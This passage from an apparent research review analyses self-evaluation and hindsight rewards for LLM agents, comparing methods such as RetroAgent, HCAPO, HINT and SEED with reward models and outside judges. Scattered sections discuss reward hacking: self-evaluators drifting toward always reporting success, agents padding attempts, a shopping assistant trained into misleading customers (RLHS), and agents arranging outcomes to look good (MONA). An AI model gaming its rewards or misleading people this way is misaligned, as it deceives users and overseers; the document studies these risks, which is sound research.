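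The comparison tests all the added rewards together, so it doesn't show how much the progress differences contribute on their own. The agreement terms are larger and might help by making the agent keep better track of the task while it acts. A run with agreement rewards but no progress reward would separate the two effects.

The 7-billion-parameter model, the only one that trained stably without the warm-up, reached 80.08 percent that way. But the same model scored 78.91 percent when it only wrote progress estimates, and 80.86 percent when the format penalty was added. So there is no clear sign that the self-assigned rewards helped without DeepSeek-V4's examples.

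### What the estimates distinguish

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the estimates were higher in successful attempts than in failed ones at the same step. On WebShop, the average difference for RePro's hindsight estimates was 6 points for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 19 for the largest. For GiGPO with progress estimates, it was below 2 points at every model size.

This comparison is biased towards RePro. The baseline agent wrote its estimates while acting, when it couldn't know how the attempt would end. RePro's evaluator knew the outcome and was instructed to end its estimates near 100 after a success, which could account for much of the gap. Comparing the estimates both agents wrote while acting would better test whether RePro had taught its agent to recognise progress.

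The smallest model gained the most from the added rewards, 6.6 points over the warmed-up baseline. This is odd because its progress estimates barely separated successes from failures, even though the prompt stated which was which. The model started from a lower score and had slightly more room to improve, but the result still suggests that the benefit doesn't depend much on accurate estimates.

Ma and colleagues report that the progress differences correlated positively with the step-level advantages in 91.5 percent of training attempts. They acknowledge that this is partly automatic, because those advantages are calculated using the progress differences.

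### Rewarding only a new best

RePro pays for every rise in the estimate, whether or not the agent has achieved the same before. *RetroAgent* pays only for exceeding a record. With φ as the completion score, the share of subtasks marked completed, the extra reward is

$$R_{\text{int}} = \max(0,\; \varphi - \Phi)$$

Here Φ is no longer a shaping potential. It is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts at this task achieved. The agent makes eight attempts each time a task comes up, so a group with two successes has a rate of 0.25. Suppose the same shopping task comes up four times:

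| Round | Record so far | Extra reward for a failure that is half complete | Extra reward for a success with every subtask complete | Successes this round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 of 8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5 of 8 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 3 of 8 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 6 of 8 |

The environment adds 10 to the reward for each success and nothing for a failure. Early on, an agent gets some reward for finding the right product even if it then buys the wrong size, but once it usually succeeds, it gets none for the same failure. The record never falls, so the bad third round doesn't restore the partial credit.

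The formula compares two different quantities, subtracting the record, a success rate over eight attempts, from the share of subtasks completed in one attempt. If the agent never succeeds at a task, the record stays at zero, and the same half-finished attempt earns 0.5 every time. *RetroAgent* presents the reward as encouraging improvement over repeated partial behaviour, but it does so only after the agent's first successes at a task. The record also matters only for tasks that recur. WebShop training ran for 150 updates with a batch size of 16, so if the training set contained many thousands of tasks, most records would never rise above zero.

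A completion score can add at most a tenth of what success earns, but GRPO can magnify its effect. If four attempts all fail and earn extra rewards of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These are as large as the advantages in a group with successes, and the model's own scores determine the entire update for that task. RePro's version of GiGPO skips this division, so its progress rewards stay small even when every attempt fails.

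*RetroAgent* may also bring back the incentive to pad attempts with unnecessary steps. Its formula gives every step the attempt's full reward and sums the discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the environment reward gives a five-step success a return of about 45 and a ten-step success about 80. In a group where every attempt succeeds, the shorter ones would fall below the average, and training would make them less likely. The objective divides each attempt's update by its number of steps, which makes the update smaller but doesn't change its direction.

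### How much the self-assigned score adds

An experiment on WebShop separates the effect of the completion score from that of *RetroAgent*'s other changes to GRPO. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 66.9% ± 1.2 |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7% ± 2.7 |
| the same, with extra reward based on success or failure | 75.0% ± 3.1 |
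| the same, with extra reward based on the self-assigned score | 79.7% ± 3.1 |

Discounting, which does not involve self-evaluation, accounts for 7.8 of the 12.8 points gained. The third row keeps the record-based formula but replaces φ with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Failed attempts then earn no extra reward, so the 4.7-point difference between the last two rows measures the value of giving them partial credit. With three runs per row, this difference is about 1.9 times its standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

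The evaluator in this experiment knew the outcome and saw a contrasting attempt. WebShop also scores each purchase by how closely it matches the request. A run that used that score as the partial credit would show whether the model's judgement adds anything to what WebShop already measures.

The full method adds written lessons from earlier attempts. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

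| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | *RetroAgent*, untrained reflection | *RetroAgent*, trained reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 77.3 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| WebShop | 66.9 | 72.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Sokoban | 11.2 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 38.3 |
| Minesweeper | 39.3 | 41.1 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

Sokoban shows by far the largest relative improvement, which makes sense because the agent almost always fails that task at first. On WebShop, the full method with untrained reflection scored 78.9 percent, no better than the 79.7 percent from using the completion score without the lessons. *RetroAgent* suggests that the two kinds of feedback may interfere with each other.

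Training the reflection helped on all four tasks with this model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate on WebShop from 71.9 to 80.5 percent but lowered it on Sokoban from 39.1 to 24.5 percent.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

The trained version of *RetroAgent*, which hides the outcome from the evaluator, rewards a correct verdict:

$$R_{\text{reflect}} = R_{\text{ext}} \times \mathbf{1}\{\text{verdict matches outcome}\}$$

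The second factor is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first is the environment reward for the attempt, included to keep the two rewards on the same scale. The list of settings gives the environment reward as 0 or 10, and the mathematical appendix sets it to 0 for a failed attempt. The possible rewards are therefore:

| | Verdict "success" | Verdict "failure" |
| --- | --- | --- |
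| Attempt succeeded | 10 | 0 |
| Attempt failed | 0 | 0 |

The model never gets a reward for reporting a failure. If it assigns an attempt a 5 percent chance of success, "success" has an expected reward of 0.5 and "failure" has an expected reward of zero. "Success" is therefore the best verdict whenever success is possible. Zhu's bonus for database agents, by contrast, gives the same reward for correctly reporting failure as for correctly reporting success.

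REINFORCE trains the reflection by multiplying the gradient of the reply's log-probability by the reward. The published formula subtracts no baseline, so a reward of zero produces no update, and only reflections that correctly report a success affect training. The update covers every token in those reflections, including the subtasks marked "completed". This could make the model mark subtasks as completed more readily after failures too, which would raise the completion scores that train its actions.

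Multiplying by a constant 10 instead of the attempt's own reward would fix the incentive. The settings list the reflection reward as 0 or 10, which is consistent with either version, but the equation and the algorithm listing use the attempt's own reward.

*RetroAgent* reports that trained reflection stayed accurate on WebShop, while untrained reflection became less accurate. The trained model's accuracy dipped slightly before step 75, then recovered and kept rising. *RetroAgent* attributes the dip to the agent's actions briefly improving faster than its reflection could adapt.

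A model that drifted towards always answering "success" could produce the same curve. Its accuracy would fall at first, while many attempts still failed, and then rise with the agent's success rate. By the end of training, the agent succeeded on 82.3 percent of test tasks, so an evaluator that called every attempt a success would be 82.3 percent accurate. The share of failed attempts that the model correctly identified could distinguish this drift from real skill, which overall accuracy cannot do.

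Raising the weight of the reflection reward from 0 to 1 increased the agent's success rate at shopping from 75.8 to 82.3 percent. But this doesn't show that the verdicts were well calibrated. As with r_C in MISE, the training may have improved the agent's actions directly through the shared weights, even if the model never learned to recognise a failed purchase.

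## Using hindsight without a written grade

A finished attempt can also train an agent without the written verdicts that MISE, RePro and *RetroAgent* use. Researchers have tried three main ways of doing this:

| Use | What the model reads | What it produces | What trains the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | the attempt so far and the successful outcome | a probability for each action already taken | a larger or smaller advantage for each action |
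| Distillation | the attempt, then advice drawn from it | new token probabilities for the same actions | the gap between the probabilities with and without the advice |
| Relabelling | the attempt | a task that the attempt did complete | imitation of the attempt as a solution to that task |

### How much likelier an action becomes

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed the likelihood approach for reinforcement learning in general. Instead of predicting what an action will lead to, they asked how much likelier it becomes once the outcome is known:

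$$\text{ratio} = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio's denominator is the policy's ordinary probability of taking action a in situation s. The numerator is the same probability among only the attempts that reached the outcome. Suppose a cooking agent checks its inventory at the start of 90 percent of all its attempts and 90 percent of the attempts that end in a finished meal. The ratio is 1, so the check made no difference. If the agent takes the knife at a certain point in 10 percent of all attempts but in 40 percent of the successful ones, the ratio is 4. By Bayes' rule, taking the knife there makes a finished meal four times as likely as it is on average.

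The ratio then decides how much of each later reward counts towards the action's advantage:

$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}(\text{ratio}_k - 1)\,\gamma^k R_k\Big]$$

The first two terms compare the action's immediate reward with the policy's average. When the ratio is 1, the later reward drops out of the sum, so the inventory check gets no credit for the meal. The expectation also covers attempts that began with a different action, so one attempt can provide evidence about actions the agent didn't take.

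The difficulty is finding the numerator. Harutyunyan and colleagues estimated it by training a separate model to predict the action from the current situation and a later one. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open practical question.

### Asking the model for the probability

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* introduces HCAPO, which replaces the separate predictor with the agent's own model. The training program puts the successful outcome in the prompt and has the model score the action it already took. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the action's tokens. The model generates no text, so scoring needs only one pass over the existing text and takes 8.3 percent of training time.

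HCAPO's score is the model's estimate of what a successful agent would do, whereas the original theory uses the real frequency among successful attempts. HCAPO also divides each score by the average score of all the actions in the same attempt, instead of by the action's own prior probability. The paper's justification is that an action's prior is the average of its hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes, which is true, but HCAPO averages over different actions under a single outcome.

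This example adds a third action, opening the fridge, which is rare and makes no difference. The three hindsight scores average 0.5.

| Action | Prior probability | Hindsight score | True ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| check the inventory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| take the knife | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| open the fridge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |

The routine action gets the most credit, and the pivotal one gets less than average. HCAPO's ratio mostly measures how predictable an action is. The program reduces the errors by taking the fifth root of each score and limiting the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. The three ratios become 1.16, 0.98 and 0.86, which are still in the wrong order.

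The substitution seems unnecessary. HCAPO calls the prior intractable because an agent can write so many different sentences. Listing every possible action is therefore impractical, but the program needs only one action's probability, which it already computes for the PPO-style update.

HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the attempt's reward, which is discounted by 5 percent for each step that remains. It then standardises the result within the group and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. A failed attempt has a reward of zero, so the ratios can't help identify its mistakes. In successful attempts, HCAPO sets any negative hindsight term to zero, so an action wrongly rated low, such as taking the knife, doesn't lose credit it already had.

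With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO succeeded on 73.8 percent of WebShop tasks and 91.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 66.1 and 77.6 percent for GRPO. GiGPO, which uses no hindsight, reached 72.8 and 90.8 percent. Averaging each step's value with the next step's raised HCAPO's ALFWorld success rate to 96.9 percent.

The ratio may contribute little to these gains. If every ratio were 1, the added term would still contain the discounted reward, which favours shorter attempts and later steps. An action taken eight steps before another gets a third less discounted reward, which is enough to cancel the largest difference the limited ratio can make. *RetroAgent*'s discounted returns, which use a different formula without hindsight, raised the same model's WebShop success by about as much as HCAPO did. HCAPO's ablation varies the weight of the entire added term, so it doesn't separate the effect of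 the ratio from that of the discount.

The researchers also report that "redundant" actions became rarer during training, but they define an action as redundant if its hindsight score is 0.9 or less. Scores would rise in any agent that became more confident in its choices, even if the choices did not improve.

Wording also adds noise, since an agent can express the same intention in many ways. *From Outcomes to Actions* introduces a method that groups actions by meaning before comparing the policy with what happens in successful attempts.

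### Teaching the model with its own hindsight

When self-distillation uses a finished attempt, the teacher (the copy of the model with extra information) rescores the agent's actions. The student can't learn what depends on facts hidden from it, so the choice of what to show the teacher matters a great deal.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several choices with Qwen3-4B in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*. Their method, HINT, was called HERO in an earlier version. After each attempt, the model reads the full record and the outcome, then writes a short diagnosis of each turn, sometimes with a corrected action. For each turn, the teacher then receives the attempt up to that point, the environment's reply, the outcome and the diagnosis, but none of the later actions.

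They trained on WebShop and on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for a simulated shop. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Training | τ-bench retail | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| Teacher sees a successful attempt by another model | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| Teacher sees the environment's reply to the action | 30.4 | 37.5 |
| Imitation of the corrected actions | 29.1 | 46.7 |
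| Teacher's disagreement turned into one reward per turn | 31.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 65.0 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 68.8 |

Showing the teacher a complete solution made the agent worse than it was before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the teacher favouring actions that match the solution, even when they make no sense given where the student is in its own attempt. They saw the same drop with a 30-billion-parameter model.

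In one of their examples, an agent that should have asked for a customer's name invents one and looks it up, and the environment replies that it can't find the user. When the teacher sees only this reply, its disagreement falls mainly on the invented name. With the diagnosis, the disagreement falls on the use of the lookup tool itself. Across all turns in which the agent picked the wrong tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the teacher's disagreement that fell on the tool's name from 2.2 to 37.6 percent.

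The method in the fifth row of the table is the closest to a process reward, because it compresses the same hindsight into one number per turn. It did worse than HINT on both tasks, by 3.5 and 8.7 points. This suggests that a single number discards useful information about where in the action the mistake lies. The evidence is weaker because the row comes from one run, while the HINT figures average three. The method also derives its reward from token probabilities, so the result doesn't directly show how written grades would compare.

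HINT beat GRPO only slightly on τ-bench, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but it made one attempt per task instead of eight and used about half the computing time. It can also learn when every attempt fails, because its training signal doesn't depend on differences in reward.

### Choosing where to correct

HINT diagnoses every turn, and many turns need no correction. Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, a separate method despite the name, have the model read each failed attempt and pick at most three steps that contributed to the failure. It writes feedback for each, and distillation changes only those actions. They tested Qwen3-4B on BFCL v3, which consists of multi-turn function calls, and AppWorld, which consists of tasks in simulated apps:

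| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.9 | 6.0 |
| GRPO | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| Feedback distilled over the whole failed attempt | 30.8 | 9.7 |
| Hints and rewards at every turn | 28.3 | 7.7 |
| HINT-SD, first relevant step only | 36.3 | 16.5 |
| HINT-SD, up to three steps | 41.9 | 18.5 |

A separate test supports the idea that the placement of feedback matters. Yeo and colleagues gave the untrained model the same feedback either at the start of a new attempt or just before the step it concerned, after replaying the earlier steps. On BFCL v3, feedback at the start raised success by 2.7 points, and feedback at the relevant step raised it by 8.7. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points.

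The model was better at finding execution errors, such as a failed function call, than errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the state. Yeo and colleagues compared the steps it selected with those that GPT-5.4-mini picked independently. The two agreed on the exact step for 85 percent of execution errors but only 57 percent of the others. An execution error usually produces a message at the step where it happens, while a reasoning error may not show until much later. When GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the feedback, the BFCL v3 score rose from 41.9 to 48.6 percent, so the small model's hindsight was limiting its training.

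Other methods change where the hindsight comes from or how much it covers. *AHEAD* (2026) uses an outside model to find the errors and write the hints. The teacher in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) sees only the environment's response to the action it is rescoring.

### One lesson for the whole attempt

In *SEED* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the current policy turns each finished attempt into a "skill", a short text that describes a reusable strategy or a mistake to avoid. The program then rescores the agent's actions with this text inserted into the prompt at every step, and compares each token's probability with and without the skill. This is a hindsight ratio with the true prior as its denominator, although it conditions on advice instead of an outcome.

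The ratio sets the strength of the update. With a sharpness setting of 1, a token that the skill makes twice as likely gets a weight of 2/3, one that it doesn't affect gets 1/2, and one that it makes half as likely gets 1/3. All the weights are positive, so in any single attempt the update reinforces even the tokens that the skill makes less likely. Over many attempts, tokens with low weights lose probability to those with higher ones. SEED adds this update to ordinary GRPO, which supplies the information about success.

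On WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 78.1 percent of the 128 test tasks with SEED, compared with 72.6 percent with GRPO, a difference of seven tasks. Qwen3-1.7B improved much more, from 38.3 to 77.3 percent. These gains can't all be attributed to self-generated hindsight, because an outside model, GLM-5.2, first wrote skills for up to 1,440 attempts, and the agent learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning began.

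Wu and colleagues' ablation on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-3B helps to divide the credit. Their published average for GRPO, 75.0 percent, doesn't match its scores on the six types of task, which average 70.7. That is the fairer figure to compare with the others, which are plain averages over the six types:

| Training | ALFWorld success |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 70.7% |
| SEED without GLM-5.2's skills | 86.0% |
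| SEED without distillation | 87.0% |
| SEED | 91.8% |

Distillation without GLM-5.2's help accounts for a gain of about 15 points, which is good evidence that the agent's own hindsight helps. But the version without distillation gained about 16 points, even though its only extra training was to describe finished attempts.

### Training on the explanation alone

That result fits the suspicion that rewarding accurate evaluation in MISE and *RetroAgent* improved the agent's actions directly through the shared weights. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tested this effect by itself. Their agent attempts a software task, then writes an explanation that identifies an important decision, the evidence for or against it and a lesson. Training makes the model more likely to write that explanation given the record of the attempt.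 The loss excludes the agent's actions, no reward weights the explanations, and the prompts for later attempts don't include them.

This improved the agent's actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, Qwen3.5-4B solved 44.2 percent before training and 49.2 percent after 20 updates. GRPO reached 48.0 percent after 40 updates. The methods differ by only six issues, but training with the explanations took less computing. The agent solved 49.0 percent after 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO's 40 updates took 8.3 hours. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Light and colleagues give the agent's score as 26.8 percent in one place and 29.0 percent in another, both above GRPO's 25.3 percent.

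The agent did equally well when the model writing the explanations had no access to the final test result. The agent may have learned enough from the tests it ran during the attempt. Freezing the explanation model lowered the score to 47.4 percent, and using a fixed set of old attempts and explanations gave 48.0 percent. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on updating the explanations as the agent changed.

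Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label the steps in a set of recorded attempts as correct or incorrect, to see how explanations affected particular actions. After ten updates using the explanations, 32 percent of the correct steps had become more likely, compared with 21 percent of the incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were nearly equal, at 44 and 45 percent. When the prompt for the explanations asked how the agent could have solved the task more directly, the agent's later attempts took 13 percent fewer turns.

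Light and colleagues also trained on single tasks that the original model had failed 64 times out of 64, which they present as learning that starts from no successes. The agent reached success rates of 1.75 percent on one task and 3.29 percent on another. These two results are weak evidence that the agent learned something new, because the tasks were chosen for having no observed successes. A model that already solved a task 3.29 percent of the time would still fail 64 times in a row about 12 percent of the time, and at 1.75 percent it would do so about a third of the time.

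### Keeping a failure as a success at something else

Relabelling leaves the actions alone and changes the task. It extends hindsight experience replay to tasks described in words.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call their version hindsight supervised learning in *Spinning Straw into Gold*. In one example, the agent is told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but it puts a mug in the fridge. A second language model reads the attempt and lists every task the agent completed, which here is putting a mug in a fridge. The program keeps the attempt up to the point where the agent completed that task, and pairs it with the task as a new instruction. The second model then labels each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new task, and the agent learns to imitate only the relevant ones.

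These labels are much like MISE's "Good" and "Bad", but an irrelevant action is left out of the training loss, whereas MISE gives a bad one a negative reward. The evaluator's judgment is also narrower, since the attempt is already known to have completed the task.

Easy tasks would soon dominate the relabelled collection, because an agent that fails at cooking still manages to pick things up. Li and colleagues therefore sample an attempt with n relevant actions out of T in proportion to

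$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha} n$$

The fraction favours attempts with little wasted effort, and the second factor favours longer tasks. With α = 1, an attempt with six relevant actions out of ten has a weight of 3.6, and a perfect two-step attempt has a weight of 2. Adding relabelled attempts to standard training raised success on ALFWorld by 8 to 32 percent. The method also beat baselines trained on the full set of original demonstrations while using less than a quarter of them.

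*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies the idea to web browsing and tool use. For example, an agent may compare seven suppliers correctly but find that the best one is slightly above the price limit. This attempt fails the original request, but it is a good answer to a request for a comparison with a higher limit. GPT-4o-mini writes the new request, and a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks that the attempt satisfies it.

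Adding relabelled failures to successful attempts improved results by 7.6 to 8.7 points on the web tasks and 7.6 to 11.4 points on the tool tasks. Ding also trained on the same failures without relabelling, and the relabelled version did 12 to 18 points better, so the benefit doesn't come from the extra text alone. Human raters judged about 97 percent of the new labels correct on the web tasks. However, the published procedure can accept a request that the first model rated slightly below the confidence threshold without showing it to the second model.

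Relabelling works best when the wrong result is something a user might reasonably ask for. If an agent burns a pepper while cooking, only the earlier steps, such as finding the knife, can be relabelled, because nobody would ask for a burnt pepper. The new label also doesn't explain why the original attempt failed.

### Inflation and inspection

Without a written verdict, an agent can't raise its reward by writing "Good" more often, but less direct forms of inflation are still possible. HCAPO scores predictable actions higher, so an agent could earn more credit by falling into habits. In SEED, a skill that only repeats what the agent did would make the same actions look better supported, although the model isn't rewarded for writing such skills. In relabelling, a generous labeller can mark a failure as a success, and the agent would then train on it as a correct demonstration.

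HCAPO's drawback is that it gives each action a number without a reason. A person can't tell whether a high score for the inventory check means the model judged the check useful or just predicted it. MISE's one-word grades also come without reasons, but a person can at least check whether they are right.

Distillation and training on explanations do produce text that people can read. Liu and colleagues checked 75 of HINT's diagnoses by hand and found 44 correct, 7 partly correct, 13 wrong and 11 useless. Some of the wrong ones attributed an earlier mistake to the latest turn, and others relied on facts that the agent couldn't have known at the time. HINT tolerates such errors because a diagnosis affects the agent only by shifting the teacher's probabilities. This also means that reading a diagnosis isn't enough to know what the agent will learn from it. Light and colleagues' method has less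 protection against errors because it trains the model to reproduce every explanation without checking whether it is true. They warn that this can reinforce plausible mistakes.

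## How it differs from learned reward models, outside judges and human feedback

Designers can get feedback on an agent's attempts from a program that checks the result, paid human raters, or a second model. Self-evaluation differs from all of these because the grades come from the same parameters that training is changing.

### How each alternative produces a number

A program is the most direct evaluator. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for BFCL v3, the benchmark of multi-turn function calls. After each turn, a program compares the state of the simulated system with the correct state and checks the agent's calls against a reference. The attempt passes only if both match. The agent can't change the result by sounding confident, but someone has to write the check, and it may be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which had experts label more than 1,300 attempts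 by web agents, found that rule-based checks tend to reject many valid attempts.

A preference reward model learns from human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training fits a model whose scores predict these choices. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

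$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. If the person chose A, training widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, the probability the model had given to B. If the person chose B, training narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.73. At a gap of 3, the predicted probability is already 0.95, so another person choosing A changes the scores little.

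A Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every prediction the same, so a score of 1.5 doesn't correspond to any share of the task completed. MISE can compare its share of good marks with the task score, but a Bradley-Terry score would first need converting to a meaningful scale.

A process reward model scores individual steps. Its input is the problem, the earlier steps and the step being scored (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). Training requires a label for every step. People can supply the labels, or a program can estimate them from rollouts, which here are new attempts that start partway through an old one.

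Suppose the cooking agent finishes the meal in 3 of 10 rollouts that start just before it takes the knife, and in 6 of 10 that start just after. The label for taking the knife is then 0.6, and the rise of 0.3 estimates what the action contributed. A needless inventory check at the same point would leave the rate near 0.3.

Rollouts measure what the agent can achieve from a given point, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But they take a lot of computation, since ten rollouts for each step of a 19-step attempt come to 190 partial attempts. OmegaPRM, one of the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, reduces the work by using binary search to find the first mistake. If the agent can still succeed from the middle of the attempt, the first fatal mistake must come later. Each test halves the number of steps left to search, so a 16-step attempt needs about four tests. Rollouts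 also need an environment that can restart from the middle of an attempt, which is possible in a text game but usually not on a live website.

Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM (2025) is a process reward model for agents. Yao and colleagues list it among the methods that need labels.

Like a self-evaluating agent, an outside language-model judge writes its verdict, but it has different parameters from the agent. Zhai and colleagues needed one because their agents practised on generated tasks that had no program to check the result. One model explored the environment, and a prompted model turned its actions into a task with a reference solution. The judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, checked the agent's attempt for each essential step of that solution, or an equivalent. It gave zero to attempts with irrelevant, repeated or invented steps that had no clear justification. It scored other attempts high if they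 were correct and low if they were not, adjusting for wasted steps and errors along the way.

Training with a large judge barely improved the agent without these scoring rules. The rules helped considerably, and adding the reference solution brought the agent close to its performance when trained on human-curated tasks.

People can also rate attempts directly. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators watched recordings of phone agents and viewed screenshots taken before and after each action. They noted whether the task was achievable, whether the agent succeeded, whether it took a good route, and whether it caused side effects or repeated itself. Reviewing attempts this closely is too slow for the thousands in a training run. People also disagree in their ratings. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about language models'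 responses, even with a shared and calibrated rubric.

### The evaluators compared

| Evaluator | Whose parameters judge | What it needs | Does it change as the policy learns? | What an auditor can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | nobody's | a result that code can check | no | the code |
| Person | nobody's | paid time for every rating | not automatically | the person's reasons |
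| Preference reward model | a separate model's | thousands of comparisons | only with retraining | a bare score |
| Process reward model | a separate model's | step labels or many rollouts | only with retraining | a score for each step |
| Outside language-model judge | a separate model's | a prompt, often a reference solution, and a model call per attempt | only if someone updates it | a written verdict, often with reasons |
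| Self-evaluation | the agent's | a prompt and a model call per attempt, plus a task score if the grades are to be calibrated | with every update | a written verdict, sometimes with reasons |

Training a separate judge takes time up front, but several agents can then share it. *SeekJudge* (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to judge computer-use agents, which took about 41 hours on eight RTX A6000 graphics processors. Six agents, from two base models in three domains, could share that judge, and each took roughly a day to train on eight A100s. MISE needs no separate judge, but it lengthens training for every new agent.

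Two language models with separate parameters can make independent mistakes, but if they learned from similar text, they may well misjudge the same attempts. A rollout label or a program check is a safer source of independent evidence because it depends on what happens in the environment rather than on a model's interpretation of the record.

The preference reward model is the hardest to audit because it gives no reason for its score. The one Baldo and colleagues used for counselling is also proprietary, so outsiders can't test it with their own examples. A written verdict is easier to question, especially if the prompt asks for evidence. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) has a judge decide whether an attempt met a given criterion. If it didn't, the judge must give the number of the step that failed and copy an exact passage from it. A program could confirm that the passage is in the record,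 but not that the step was a mistake. A self-evaluating agent could use the same format, but MISE's prompt forbids explanations.

### Outside judges and people can use hindsight too

An evaluator is external if its parameters are separate from the agent's, and it uses hindsight if its input includes what happened after the step it scores. The two properties are easy to confuse because MISE and similar methods combine self-evaluation with hindsight, while a process reward model usually uses neither. Its training labels contain information about the future from rollouts, but it scores each step using only the attempt so far.

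In *AgentEvolver*, Zhai and colleagues combined an outside judge with hindsight. After an attempt, Qwen-Max read all the steps and the final score, wrote a short analysis of each step, and marked each one "GOOD" or "BAD". If the score was positive, a step was good if it had contributed to the solution; otherwise, it was good only if it had corrected or limited an error. The program converted the marks to 1 and −1, as in MISE, then standardised them and added them to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.1. The paper calls this "self-attributing", although the judge was a different model from the agents in training, which were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

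The step marks raised the smaller agent's average score across AppWorld and BFCL v3 from 41.3 to 47.6 percent, and the larger agent's by 4.6 points. With the marks and no separate outcome reward, the smaller agent averaged only 35.7 percent, mainly because it did much worse on AppWorld. On BFCL v3, it scored slightly higher with the marks alone (51.3 percent) than with the outcome reward alone (49.0 percent). This doesn't show that the outcome was unnecessary, because Qwen-Max was given the score when it produced the marks.

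These gains exceed the one point that uncalibrated self-grades added to LLaMA3-8B's test score in the cooking game. Separate parameters may not explain the difference, because Qwen-Max also knew the outcome and reasoned before giving each grade, and the tasks and training algorithm were different.

Qwen-Max's prompt also counted any score above zero as positive, but the judge that produced the scores gave many incorrect attempts a low score above zero and gave zero only for particular faults. Unless the program shifted the scores first, Qwen-Max would have graded some failed attempts under the rules for success.

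Methods also differ in how much they tell an outside evaluator about the result. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gives its critic the official score and instructs it to base its suggestions strictly on that score. *When the Critic Falls Behind* instead tells its judge not to guess whether the attempt succeeded. That should make the judge less likely to praise every step of a successful attempt, which is a risk in RePro. But the judge can still read the later steps, so it may infer the outcome anyway.

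People's ratings also depend on when they are asked. In ordinary human feedback, a rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025), training a shopping assistant on such immediate ratings taught it to mislead customers about whether products met their needs, because the customers were satisfied until the purchase arrived. The assistant became more truthful when raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating.

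In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) argue for judging actions before their consequences are known. An overseer rates each action by how promising it looks, and training optimises the action for that rating alone, so later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions. Training therefore doesn't reward an agent for starting a multi-step scheme with steps the overseer wouldn't approve, even if the scheme ends in a high score.

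Hindsight catches an action that looked sensible but turned out badly, such as frying the pepper that was already fried. Approval in advance protects against a different failure, in which the agent arranges for the outcome to look good, but the overseer can't reward a useful action whose value becomes clear only later. Hindsight self-evaluation doesn't protect against such an agent, because the evaluator reads a record that the agent's own actions helped to produce.

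### When the agent's own network is also the reward model

Several systems fall between self-evaluation and a separate reward model. The best-known early one is Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding language model of 2024. The model wrote several replies to an instruction and scored each out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring reply more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one, and the improved model judged the next round. It judged single replies, so it had no later observations to learn from. Its grades also replaced a missing task score, whereas MISE adds grades to an existing one.

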